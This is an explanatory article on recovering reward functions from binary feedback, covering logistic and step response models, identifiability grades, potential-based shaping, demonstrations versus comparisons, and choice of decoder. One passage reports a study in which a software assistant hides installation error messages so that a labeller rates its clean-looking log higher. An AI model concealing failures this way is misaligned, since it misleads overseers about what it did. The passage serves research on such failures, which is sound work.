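# Recovering reward functions from binary feedback when the answers are nearly deterministic

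## Rewards, yes-or-no answers and what identifying a reward means

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program works out from data how good different outcomes are. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot) adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many real tasks, nobody can write down a good formula for that reward, but people can answer simple questions, such as whether one summary is better than another or whether a robot picked up the cup. The learner then has to infer the rewards from these yes-or-no answers. Somewhat surprisingly, how much it can infer depends on how often the answers are wrong.

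### Rewards, returns and policies

A reward function assigns each outcome, or each pair of state and action, a number that measures how good it is. If a task involves only one decision, as when a chatbot writes one reply to one prompt, nothing more is needed. Longer tasks also need a description of how one situation leads to the next, usually a Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define this process by six parts in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, the reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

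One run through such a process is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A labeller (whoever or whatever answers the questions) can compare two trajectories or two replies, so r(i) denotes either the reward of an outcome i or the return of a trajectory i. The reward gap between two compared items i and j is r(i) − r(j).

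### What the learner gets to see

The most common data are comparisons. The learner records each one as a triplet of context, preferred item and other item, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar do in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The usual reason for asking for comparisons instead of scores, given by Rawat in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), is that an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably pick the better of two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists human annotators, expert raters, other AI systems and task verifiers (programs that check a result automatically) as sources of labels.

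A success label is a single bit about a single item, such as whether an attempt worked or whether a reply was good. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training language models that needs only labels of this kind. A success label in effect compares an item with a fixed threshold instead of with a second item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses two explicit thresholds, one lower and one higher, and gives each reply a label for whether its quality exceeds each one.

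Unlike comparisons and success labels, demonstrations are not binary feedback. An expert does the task, and the learner observes which action the expert takes in each state. Inferring the reward from these observations is called inverse reinforcement learning. It belongs with the other two because each action is also an answer, in that the expert chose it over the other available actions.

### From rewards to answers: the response model

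None of these data contain rewards. To infer rewards from the answers, the learner has to assume a response model, which specifies the probability of each answer given the reward. Two response models matter most.

The logistic response model, or Bradley-Terry model, is

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. The formula depends only on the gap in reward, so items of equal reward each win half the time, and the better item wins more often as the gap widens. Economists call this a binary logit model.

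The step response model has no such gradation:

P(i beats j) = 1 if r(i) > r(j), and 0 if r(i) < r(j).

The better item always wins, however small its lead. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this model deterministic preferences and uses it before the logistic model. Skalse and colleagues treat it as noiseless comparison.

Suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, have rewards 0, 1 and 6. They could be a poor reply, a slightly better one and an excellent one, all to the same prompt.

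| Question | Reward gap | Better item wins, logistic model | Worse item wins, logistic model | Better item wins, step model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B or A | 1 | 0.731 | about 1 time in 4 | 1 |
| C or B | 5 | 0.9933 | about 1 time in 149 | 1 |
| C or A | 6 | 0.9975 | about 1 time in 404 | 1 |

Many authors also multiply the gap by a constant β before applying the sigmoid. Skalse and colleagues call β the inverse temperature, so a large β means few mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* instead uses β for the noise, so a large β means many mistakes, and a number copied from a paper can mislead unless the reader checks which convention it follows. A gap of 5 with an inverse temperature of 1 gives the same answer probabilities as a gap of 2.5 with an inverse temperature of 2, so any claim about the size of a gap presupposes a value for β, which is 1 in the example.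 The reward in the Bradley-Terry model is scale-free, as Raheja and Pochhi describe it, only if β is also unknown. With β held at 1, doubling every reward in the example would raise B's chance against A from 0.731 to 0.881, a change that a learner with enough answers would detect.

The same idea goes by several names. Raheja and Pochhi call it a preference model or a likelihood model, and other authors prefer "rationality model". *From Approximation to Emergence* uses "sigmoid link" for the logistic case. For demonstrations, *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) uses "observation model". In its formula, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. If the expert has only two actions, this is the logistic model again, applied to the difference between the two actions'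 Q values.

Any response model is a guess about the labeller. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the logistic model as a local approximation to a messier process. Pukdee and colleagues go further and start from the probability, for each pair, that one item beats the other, which doesn't require a reward. Comparison data contain those probabilities whether or not any reward function could have produced them. Everything about rewards comes from the model that the learner adds.

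### From answers to rewards: the decoder

A decoder is the rule a learner uses to turn answers or behaviour into a reward, and it usually inverts a response model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a map from a reward function to behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning as the inverse map, from behaviour to a reward function.

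For the logistic model one can write the inverse down. If p is the probability that i beats j, then

r(i) − r(j) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

A probability of 0.731 gives a gap of 1 between B and A, and a probability of 0.9933 gives a gap of 5 between C and B. With A set to 0 by convention, these gaps recover the rewards 0, 1 and 6. The step model cannot be inverted this way, because every positive gap produces a probability of 1.

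A decoder can be trained from examples, without a formula for how people choose. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to map trajectories directly to rewards, using a dataset of human behaviour for which the rewards are already known. This approach still assumes that the behaviour in the training examples resembles that of the people whose rewards the model will later infer.

In practice the learner has a finite list of answers and not the probabilities themselves, so it cannot simply apply the inverse formula. It searches for the reward function that makes the observed answers likely, and the standard measure is the log-loss:

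L(r) = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

The sum runs over the n answers. For each of them y is 1 or 0 according to the answer observed, and p is the probability of a 1 that the response model gives for that question when the reward is r. For a comparison under the logistic model each term reduces to −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), so that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward gaps. A companion quantity is the conditional entropy of the answers,

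H(Y | X) = −E[ q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) ],

where q is the true probability of a 1 on a given question and E averages over the questions. It measures the uncertainty left in the answer once the question is known, and no model can reach a lower expected log-loss.

### Identifiable, or just short of data

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data could, in principle, determine its parameters. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models in systems biology, defines this precisely. Each parameter value implies a probability distribution over the data, and the model is identifiable if different values always imply different distributions. If two values imply the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

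For rewards, the parameter is the reward function and the data are the answers. Comparisons can't meet the definition literally, because adding 10 to every reward leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged. Theorists therefore say that answers identify a reward "up to" a stated set of changes, and they call all the rewards that imply the same feedback compatible. Under the logistic model, if there are enough comparisons to link all the outcomes, rewards are identified up to an added constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next. In Rawat's small example about keeping or replacing an engine, the recovered rewards are too low by 0.76 at low mileage and too high by 0.10 at high mileage, but the difference between keeping and replacing is correct at both.

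Preston and colleagues distinguish structural identifiability, meaning that unlimited, noise-free data would determine a parameter, from practical identifiability, meaning that a finite, noisy sample determines it precisely enough to be useful. Practical identifiability requires structural identifiability. For rewards, the randomness of the answers is part of the response model, so the ideal case is an unlimited number of answers that are still random, rather than noise-free ones.

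The three outcomes show both kinds of failure. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether C is worth 6 or 9, so the gap between C and B could be 5 or 8. Under the step model, the two reward functions imply identical answers to every question, a structural failure that no number of further answers can fix. Under the logistic model, they imply different probabilities of preferring C to B, 0.9933 and 0.99966, so the gap is identifiable. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Noisy logistic comparisons leave less of the reward undetermined than noiseless ones do, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap, while noiseless answers reveal only the order. The theorem assumes unlimited answers and a labeller who follows the logistic model, and they acknowledge that neither assumption holds in practice.

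With 300 answers, 100 for each pair, the order of A, B and C is almost certain to be recovered. The chance that B fails to win most of its 100 comparisons with A is below one in a million, and the risk for C is even smaller. The size of C's lead is much less certain, because the estimate depends on one or two answers. If the gap between C and B is 5, C has a 40% chance of winning all 200 of its comparisons; if the gap is 8, the chance is 96%. A perfect record therefore favours 8 over 5 by only 2.4 to 1. A single loss to B would instead favour 5 by about 8 to 1, and one careless click could produce that loss.

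Preston and colleagues give a similar example, the model f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. Small values of θ are easy to recover, but the curve flattens as θ grows, and large values become impossible to tell apart in practice. The sigmoid flattens in the same way. The probability rises by 23 percentage points as the gap grows from 0 to 1, but only by about 0.6 points as it grows from 5 to 8.

### Three things that can be nearly deterministic

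C and B are a problem because the answers are near-deterministic, meaning their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The literature also uses this word for two other things, and results about those may not apply here.

Answers are near-deterministic when the labeller almost always gives the same reply to the same question. This is the sense that matters for comparisons and success labels, and the term has this meaning throughout unless qualified. Raheja and Pochhi note that Direct Preference Optimization, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model, tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic.

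An expert's actions are near-deterministic when the expert almost always does the same thing in the same state. In the formula for demonstrations, this happens as the temperature, 1/β, goes to zero, and in the limit the expert always takes a best action. The demonstrations then show which action is best but not by how much, as with B and C. It was already known that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch make progress by studying experts whose choices keep some randomness.

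An environment's transitions are near-deterministic when each action in a given state almost always leads to the same next state. People's choices can be deterministic even when transitions are not. For example, a poker player may bet by a fixed rule while the cards stay random. Transitions affect how much the learner needs to know about the reward. If every action has a certain outcome, the learner can choose well knowing only that C is better than B and B is better than A. But if one action leads to A or C with equal probability and another always leads to B, this ranking doesn't determine which action is better. Suppose A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 1. If C has a reward of 6, the gamble has an expected reward of 3 and is better than B. If C has a reward of 1.5, the gamble has an expected reward of 0.75 and is worse than B.

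## Deciding how much of the reward has to be recovered

A learner rarely needs the exact reward. Picking the best of several replies only requires knowing which one is best, but weighing a risky plan against a safe one requires knowing how much better the good outcomes are. In the general test given by Skalse and colleagues, feedback is sufficient for a particular use if all reward functions that imply the same feedback give the same result in that use. If two of them give different results, more feedback of the same kind won't help.

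Anyone claiming to have recovered a reward therefore needs to specify how much of it they recovered. The table lists five grades of recovery, from strongest to weakest, for outcomes A, B and C with true rewards 0, 1 and 6. The second column shows what a learner could report and still be correct at each grade.

| What the learner recovers | An acceptable report for 0, 1, 6 | Feedback that can deliver it, with unlimited data |
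| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact values | 0, 1, 6 | Logistic comparisons with a known β, including some with an item of known reward |
| Values up to a constant | 10, 11, 16 | Logistic comparisons with a known β |
| Values up to a constant and a positive scale | 10, 12, 22 | Logistic comparisons with an unknown β, or noiseless choices between gambles |
| Order only | 0, 5, 6 | Noiseless comparisons |
| Same best choice | 5, 0, 6 | Choices by an expert who always takes the best option |

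### Exact values, constants and scales

Comparisons give only the differences between rewards, so recovering exact values requires an item whose reward the learner already knows. Skalse and colleagues use a trajectory fragment with no steps, which has a return of zero by definition. If a labeller who follows the logistic model compares a single step with this empty fragment, the difference between the two is the step's reward, and enough such comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. The result depends on people scoring the empty fragment at exactly zero, and it is unclear whether they can sensibly compare one movement of a robot arm with nothing at all.

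Few uses need this much. Suppose C's reward is 5 higher than B's, and replacing B with C carries a penalty of 3 in the same units. The replacement is worthwhile, and adding 10 to every reward wouldn't change that. Halving every reward would reverse the decision, because the gap would fall to 2.5. This kind of decision requires knowing the rewards up to an additive constant, which logistic comparisons with a known β provide.

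The comparisons also have to connect the items in question. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, points out that comparisons made only within domains don't determine how rewards in different domains relate. If a dataset compares poems only with poems and computer programs only with computer programs, it fixes the reward differences within each group, but adding 100 to every poem's reward would not change the probability of any answer.

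If β is unknown, the reward's scale is unknown too. This problem can also arise with a more flexible response model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows that if a model learns a separate noise level for each reply, multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same positive number leaves every comparison probability unchanged. The paper's method removes this ambiguity by using two known thresholds that each reply can pass or fail. How often a reply passes the lower threshold but not the higher one depends on its noise level, and once the learner knows that level, it can work out the reward from the pass rates.

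### Returns without the reward of each step

In tasks with several steps, logistic comparisons between whole trajectories determine the return of each trajectory up to a constant, but they don't determine how the reward is spread over the steps. This freedom is usually called potential-based shaping, and a two-step task is enough to derive it.

A robot has to bring someone a drink. It can hand over a plastic cup immediately, which earns a reward of 6 and ends the task. Or it can walk to a cupboard, which earns 0, and then either fetch a glass, which earns 10, or break it, which earns 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, the return is 6 for the plastic cup, 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for fetching the glass, and 0 for breaking it.

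Now give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward of every step from a state s to a state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For a trajectory that passes through s₀, s₁ and s₂, the new return is

G′ = [R₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[R₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = G − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂).

The potential of the middle state cancels. Over any number of steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only those of the first and last states. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains this in its account of the transformation, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. If the final state has a potential of zero, the return of every trajectory from a given starting state changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

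In the drinks task, let the cupboard have a potential of 10 and the start and end a potential of 0.

| Route | Original step rewards | Original return | Shaped step rewards | Shaped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand over the plastic cup | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Walk, then fetch the glass | 0, 10 | 9 | 9, 0 | 9 |
| Walk, then break the glass | 0, 0 | 0 | 9, −10 | 0 |

No comparison between these routes can distinguish the two reward functions. In the original, the robot earns its reward by fetching the glass, while in the shaped version it earns the reward by walking to the cupboard and loses it if the glass breaks.

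Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential at every starting state, plus arbitrary changes to steps that no trajectory from a starting state can include. Binary answers cause little of this ambiguity, because knowing the exact return of every trajectory would only remove the constant that shaping can add to all returns.

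This ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the best policy depends on the reward only through the returns, and that adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

Their main subject, though, is a case where the guarantee fails because the labeller sees only part of what happened. In their example, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, and the labeller rates the clean-looking log above the one that shows the errors. If what happened fully determines what the labeller sees, the standard method recovers, up to a constant, the returns the labeller believed were achieved, but the policy that maximizes those returns may be a bad one.

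Shaping also preserves the ranking of policies that begin in the same way, even if the environment's transitions change. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses this freedom to replace a learned reward with an equivalent one that people can read more easily. In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, the final states must have a potential of zero, because otherwise their potential would remain in the return.

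Other uses are less tolerant:

- *Reading the reward step by step.* Someone who inspects the shaped version above would conclude that the designer wanted the robot to stand at the cupboard.
- *Comparing runs with different starting points.* Suppose some runs begin at the cupboard. Fetching the glass from there has an original return of 10, which is better than the plastic cup's 6, but its shaped return is 0, which is worse. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that some potential can always produce a reversal of this kind when two sets of trajectories have different distributions of starting states.
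- *Changing the discount rate.* With a rate of 0.5, the original reward makes the plastic cup (6) better than the glass (5). The shaped reward still gives the glass 9.

Asking for more kinds of comparison can remove some of this ambiguity. If the labeller also compares runs that begin at the cupboard with runs that begin elsewhere, the answers rule out the shaping in the table, because that shaping gives two starting states different potentials. Comparisons of fragments of runs, including the empty fragment, rule out shaping altogether.

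### Why the order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain

Knowing how A, B and C rank may not be enough to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The earlier example showed this when C's reward was uncertain, and it is also true when B's is. If the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 6, the gamble is better, because its expected reward is 3 and B's is 1. If B's reward is 5 instead, B is better than the gamble by 2. A learner that assumes the wrong set of rewards loses 2 on average each time it makes this choice. Further error-free answers about A, B and C as certain outcomes would not correct it, because both sets give the same ranking.

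An unknown constant and positive scale would not have changed which option is better here. With rewards of 10, 12 and 22, the gamble has an expected reward of 16, which is still higher than B's. More generally, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic result on choices under risk shows that preferences between gambles fix the values of outcomes up to a constant and a positive scale. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to trajectories. Answers about gambles can therefore reveal the relative sizes of rewards even when the labeller never errs. For example, if B has a reward of 1, the labeller would be indifferent between B and the gamble when the chance of C is 1/6, and if B has a reward of 5, when the chance is 5/6.

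Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a person may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the risky policy earns 5.5 on average. Taking the square root of each amount keeps 0, 5 and 11 in the same order, but the safe policy then scores 2.24 and the risky one averages 1.66. If comparisons of guaranteed outcomes are answered without error, a learner can't determine from them which of the two scales to use.

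Recovering the order of the rewards is enough when the program only has to pick an outcome. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore argues that a reward model used to choose among replies only has to rank them correctly. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for training a language model to win comparisons. If labellers follow the logistic model, any objective that strictly increases with the probability of winning has the same solution, which is to give only the highest-reward replies.

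Knowing the order of the rewards is no longer enough when training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, as much language model training does. If the penalty is λ times the divergence from the starting model, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward. Suppose λ = 1 and the model starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C. With rewards of 0, 1 and 6, the trained model gives B 0.7% of the time. With rewards of 0, 5 and 6, it gives B about 27% of the time. The order is the same in both cases, so the learner needs the sizes of the rewards even though the outcomes are certain.

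Noiseless answers can reveal more about rewards in longer tasks, because a return adds several rewards together. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, taking one action once is exactly as good as taking another twice in a row. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first action's reward must be 1.9 times the second's, so error-free answers reveal the relative size of the rewards as well as their order. In another of their examples, only one step has a non-zero reward, and noiseless answers show only that it is positive. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount rate is at least 0.5, the order of all conceivable trajectories determines the returns up to a constant and a positive scale. These include trajectories that the environment could never produce, and the labeller would have to correctly compare long sequences with nearly equal returns. When a chatbot writes a single reply, there are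 no such sequences to compare, so noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the replies.

### What demonstrations leave open

The weakest grade in the table requires only that the learned reward have the same best policies as the true one. The behaviour of an expert who always acts optimally is enough to learn such a reward, provided that the expert takes each of the tied best actions some of the time. Without that condition, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

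In the drinks task, an optimal expert walks to the cupboard and fetches the glass. If the other rewards stay as they are, this behaviour is consistent with any reward below 9 for the plastic cup, including −1,000, and with any reward below 10 for breaking the glass. All of these reward functions have the same best policy, but they can have different second-best policies. This matters because learning programs often fail to find the best policy. Skalse and Abate therefore argue that a reward should put all policies in the right order. Suppose the robot never learns to fetch the glass without breaking it. Under the true reward, choosing the plastic cup would be better, but under a learned reward of −1,000 for the cup, walking to the cupboard and breaking the glass would be better.

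Ranking all policies correctly requires something close to the third grade. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shaping and positive scaling alone correspond exactly to multiplying the returns of trajectories from a single starting state by a positive number and adding a constant.

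S′-redistribution arises when the reward of a step can depend on where the step leads. Suppose a door leads to a dry floor or a wet one with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for dry and 0 for wet have the same average as 5 for each, so an agent deciding whether to use the door should make the same choice under either pair.

An expert whose choices are noisy in the way the logistic model assumes reveals more about the reward than a perfect expert, just as a noisy labeller reveals more than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues show that the behaviour of such an expert, with a known β, determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. Comparable results hold for experts whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. Knowing the reward to this extent is enough to rank all policies correctly in the environment where the expert acted. Logistic comparisons of trajectories still determine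 more of the reward, for two reasons. First, an expert chooses among actions in the current state and never compares starting states, so the potentials at the starting states can differ. Second, the expert chooses before knowing whether the floor will be wet, while a labeller who compares two finished trajectories can see which floor the robot reached.

The difference becomes important when the environment changes. If the door now leads to a dry floor nine times in ten, rewards of 10 and 0 average 9, while rewards of 5 and 5 still average 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can have any average at all in the new environment. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the designer can safely assume that the reward depends only on the current state and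 action, S′-redistribution is no longer possible.

### How fast demonstrations and comparisons narrow the possibilities

These results all assume unlimited data, and with little data the ranking of demonstrations and comparisons can reverse. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine both situations in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer can choose examples that convey it to a learner efficiently. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to find the weights. The teacher never makes a mistake, so each comparison rules out the weights that would put the two trajectories in the wrong order. The measure of ambiguity is the volume of weights that remain.

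Their main test uses a small grid with two kinds of cell, so the reward weights still consistent with the feedback form a wedge of a disk. They drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of a single type, repeating the draw 100 times for each number of pieces. Demonstrations always left the smallest wedge, which was already narrow after one demonstration. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first and came close to demonstrations only at 15 or more. Trajectory corrections and emergency stops narrowed the wedge slowly and then levelled off.

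With unlimited data, comparisons left the smallest region of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons narrow the region more than demonstrations because optimal demonstrations show only that the best trajectories are better than the alternatives from the same start, while comparisons can also rank two poor trajectories against each other. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, assuming the demonstrations don't already imply every comparison. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which probably holds in most reasonably large environments.

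In the experiment, the gap between comparisons and demonstrations narrowed, but comparisons did not overtake demonstrations anywhere in the measured range. The reversal comes from the unlimited-data analysis. Counting each demonstration as one piece of feedback also favors demonstrations. An expert who passes through five states with four possible actions in each shows that the chosen actions are at least as good as fifteen alternatives in total, whereas a comparison gives a single inequality. The count also doesn't measure how long a person would need to provide either one.

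The wedge also measures only the direction of the weights. Doubling every weight doesn't change any error-free answer, so even unlimited comparisons in this study would not determine the weights' scale.

Some ambiguity remains however much feedback the teacher gives in one environment. If the trajectories there never differ in some feature, the teacher's answers can't reveal that feature's weight, and the learned reward may fail in another environment where the feature matters. Larian and colleagues tested 200 randomly generated grid layouts and found that some narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge, while others left a much larger region.

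They then tested a method that chooses informative environments before choosing the questions to ask in them. Across 50 layouts of a lava-avoidance task, the average loss of return was zero for rewards learned from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, and 0.188 for rewards learned from emergency stops. When they drew feedback at random across environments, even emergency stops did better than comparisons, because two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched the lava.

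## Choosing the decoder that turns answers into rewards

Most of the results so far about the size of a reward gap assume that the labeller follows the logistic response model, which nobody can verify by direct observation. Given enough answers, a learner can observe that B beats A with probability 0.731 and C beats B with probability 0.9933. The logistic model converts these probabilities to rewards of 0, 1 and 6 for A, B and C. Other decoders give different rewards, and the differences are much larger for C than for B.

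### One set of answers, four sets of rewards

Choosing a decoder means making an assumption about labellers' errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives the two best-known decoders from the same setup, in which each labeller adds an individual error to each item's reward and picks the item with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows a standard normal distribution, i beats j with probability Φ(r(i) − r(j)), where Φ(t) is the area under the normal curve to the left of t. This is Thurstone's 1927 model, and its decoder is the probit, the inverse of Φ. After rescaling, the two S-shaped curves look nearly identical on a plot. The paper attributes the choice of the logistic curve to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

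Neither curve allows for a labeller who sometimes clicks without reading. If a share λ of the answers are coin flips (the lapse rate), the logistic model becomes

P(i beats j) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) σ(r(i) − r(j)).

To decode an answer probability, the learner corrects for the coin flips and then takes the log-odds. With a lapse rate of 1% and an observed probability of 0.9933, the corrected probability is (0.9933 − 0.005)/0.99 = 0.9983, and the log-odds are log(0.9983/0.0017), or about 6.4.

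The step decoder takes the majority answer. The step model can't produce a probability of 0.731, so a learner that uses it has to treat the minority answers as errors.

| Decoder | Gap between B and A | Gap between C and B | Ratio of the gaps | Rewards of A, B, C | Implied chance that C beats A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 0, 1, 6 | 0.9975 |
| Probit | 0.62 | 2.47 | 4.0 | 0, 0.62, 3.09 | 0.9990 |
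| Logistic, 1% lapse rate | 1.01 | 6.37 | 6.3 | 0, 1.01, 7.38 | 0.9944 |
| Step | positive | positive | unknown | order only | 1 |

The probit and logistic decoders use different units, so the fair comparison is between the ratios of their rewards. These ratios differ enough to change decisions. For example, an agent might choose between B for certain and a gamble that yields C with probability 0.18 and A otherwise. The gamble is worth more than B under the logistic rewards (1.08 against 1) but less under the probit rewards (0.56 against 0.62). If the chance of C drops to 0.15, B is worth more under the logistic rewards, but the gamble is still worth more under the rewards from the decoder with lapses (1.11 against 1.01).

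### Why the large gap moves most

In 10,000 comparisons of C with B, B wins about 67. If 1% of the answers are lapses, 100 are random, and B wins about 50 of those. The reward gap then accounts for only about 17 wins, so the gap must be larger. In 10,000 comparisons of B with A, A wins about 2,689, so removing 50 barely changes the estimated gap.

The large gap is also very sensitive to the lapse rate. It rises from 5.47 at a rate of 0.5% to 8.54 at 1.3%, while the gap between B and A stays between 1.00 and 1.02. Above about 1.34%, no finite gap fits, because random clicks alone would give B more wins than it had.

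The logistic and probit decoders differ because their curves have different tails. Under the logistic model, each extra unit of reward gap eventually divides the error probability by about 2.7. Under the probit model, the divisor keeps growing, so a smaller extra gap explains the same rare errors. The two decoders therefore disagree more as the answers get more certain. If C lost to B only once in a million comparisons, the logistic decoder would make that gap 13.8 times the gap between B and A, and the probit decoder would make it 7.7 times.

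Even with the right curve, a small error in a probability near 1 becomes a large error in the reward gap. The slope of the log-odds is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 5 at a probability of 0.731 and about 150 at 0.9933. For neural-network reward models, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves a bound on the error in a reward gap that equals the bound on the error in the probability multiplied by this same factor.

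### Testing a decoder with a third comparison

Two probabilities can't show which decoder is right, since each decoder can fit both exactly. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) defines two combinations of response model and reward as observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of answers. If the labeller only compares B with A and C with B, the logistic model with rewards 0, 1 and 6 is observationally equivalent to the normal-curve model with rewards 0, 0.62 and 3.09.

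Comparing C with A distinguishes the models, because the gap between them must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The last column of the table gives each model's prediction. C loses to A about once in 404 comparisons under the logistic model, once in 1,000 under the normal curve and once in 178 under the logistic model with lapses.

These events are all rare, so the test needs many answers. In 1,000 comparisons of C with A, the logistic model predicts 2.5 wins for A and the normal curve predicts 1, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 8,000 comparisons, they predict about 20 and 8, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The model with lapses predicts 45. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the first two probabilities are known exactly, and the learner has to estimate one of them from rare events too.

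A learner who considers both complications at once can't tell from three items which curve the labeller follows. Suppose the labeller follows the normal curve but answers 0.36% of questions at random. With suitable rewards, this labeller produces 0.731, 0.9933 and 0.9975, the same three probabilities as a logistic labeller who never lapses. The ratio of the reward gaps is about 4.2 for this labeller and 5 for the logistic one. The two gaps and the lapse rate are three unknowns, enough to fit three probabilities. A fourth item would help, since it adds three more probabilities and only one more unknown.

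Few datasets permit such a test. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that each reply in a typical language-model dataset appears in only one comparison, so there are no repeated pairs and no triangles. They contrast this with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the replies of two chatbots. One arena collected over 1.7 million votes on 130 models, but that still averages only about 200 votes per pair of models.

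### Separating the loss from the decoder

The theory of composite losses shows when changing the training loss can't avoid the problem. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) splits a composite loss into a part that evaluates predicted probabilities and a link, which converts a probability into a score on an unlimited scale. For comparisons, the link is the decoder and its inverse is the response model.

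A loss on probabilities is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability q. The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) for the log-loss and p − q for half the squared error. Both slopes are zero only at p = q, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both losses lead to predictions of 0.731 and 0.9933. The link then determines whether these become gaps of 1 and 5 or of 0.62 and 2.47.

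The loss matters when the model can't match every probability. Reid and Williamson show that the slope for any differentiable proper loss is (p − q) times a weight that depends on p. For the squared error the weight is always 1. For the log-loss it is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a given discrepancy near 0.9933 counts about 30 times as much as the same discrepancy near 0.731.

Many training methods write the loss directly in terms of the score gap v, with no mention of a probability. The loss then contains a hidden link. If φ(v) is the loss when the item with the score advantage v wins, and φ′ is its slope, Reid and Williamson prove that the only consistent way to read v as a probability is

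p = φ′(−v) / (φ′(−v) + φ′(v)).

For the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−v)), this formula gives the ordinary sigmoid. For the exponential loss, e^(−v), it gives σ(2v), so training on the answers about A, B and C yields gaps of 0.5 and 2.5. The two decoders differ only in the scale of v, but putting a gap of 2.5 into the ordinary sigmoid would give 0.924 instead of 0.9933.

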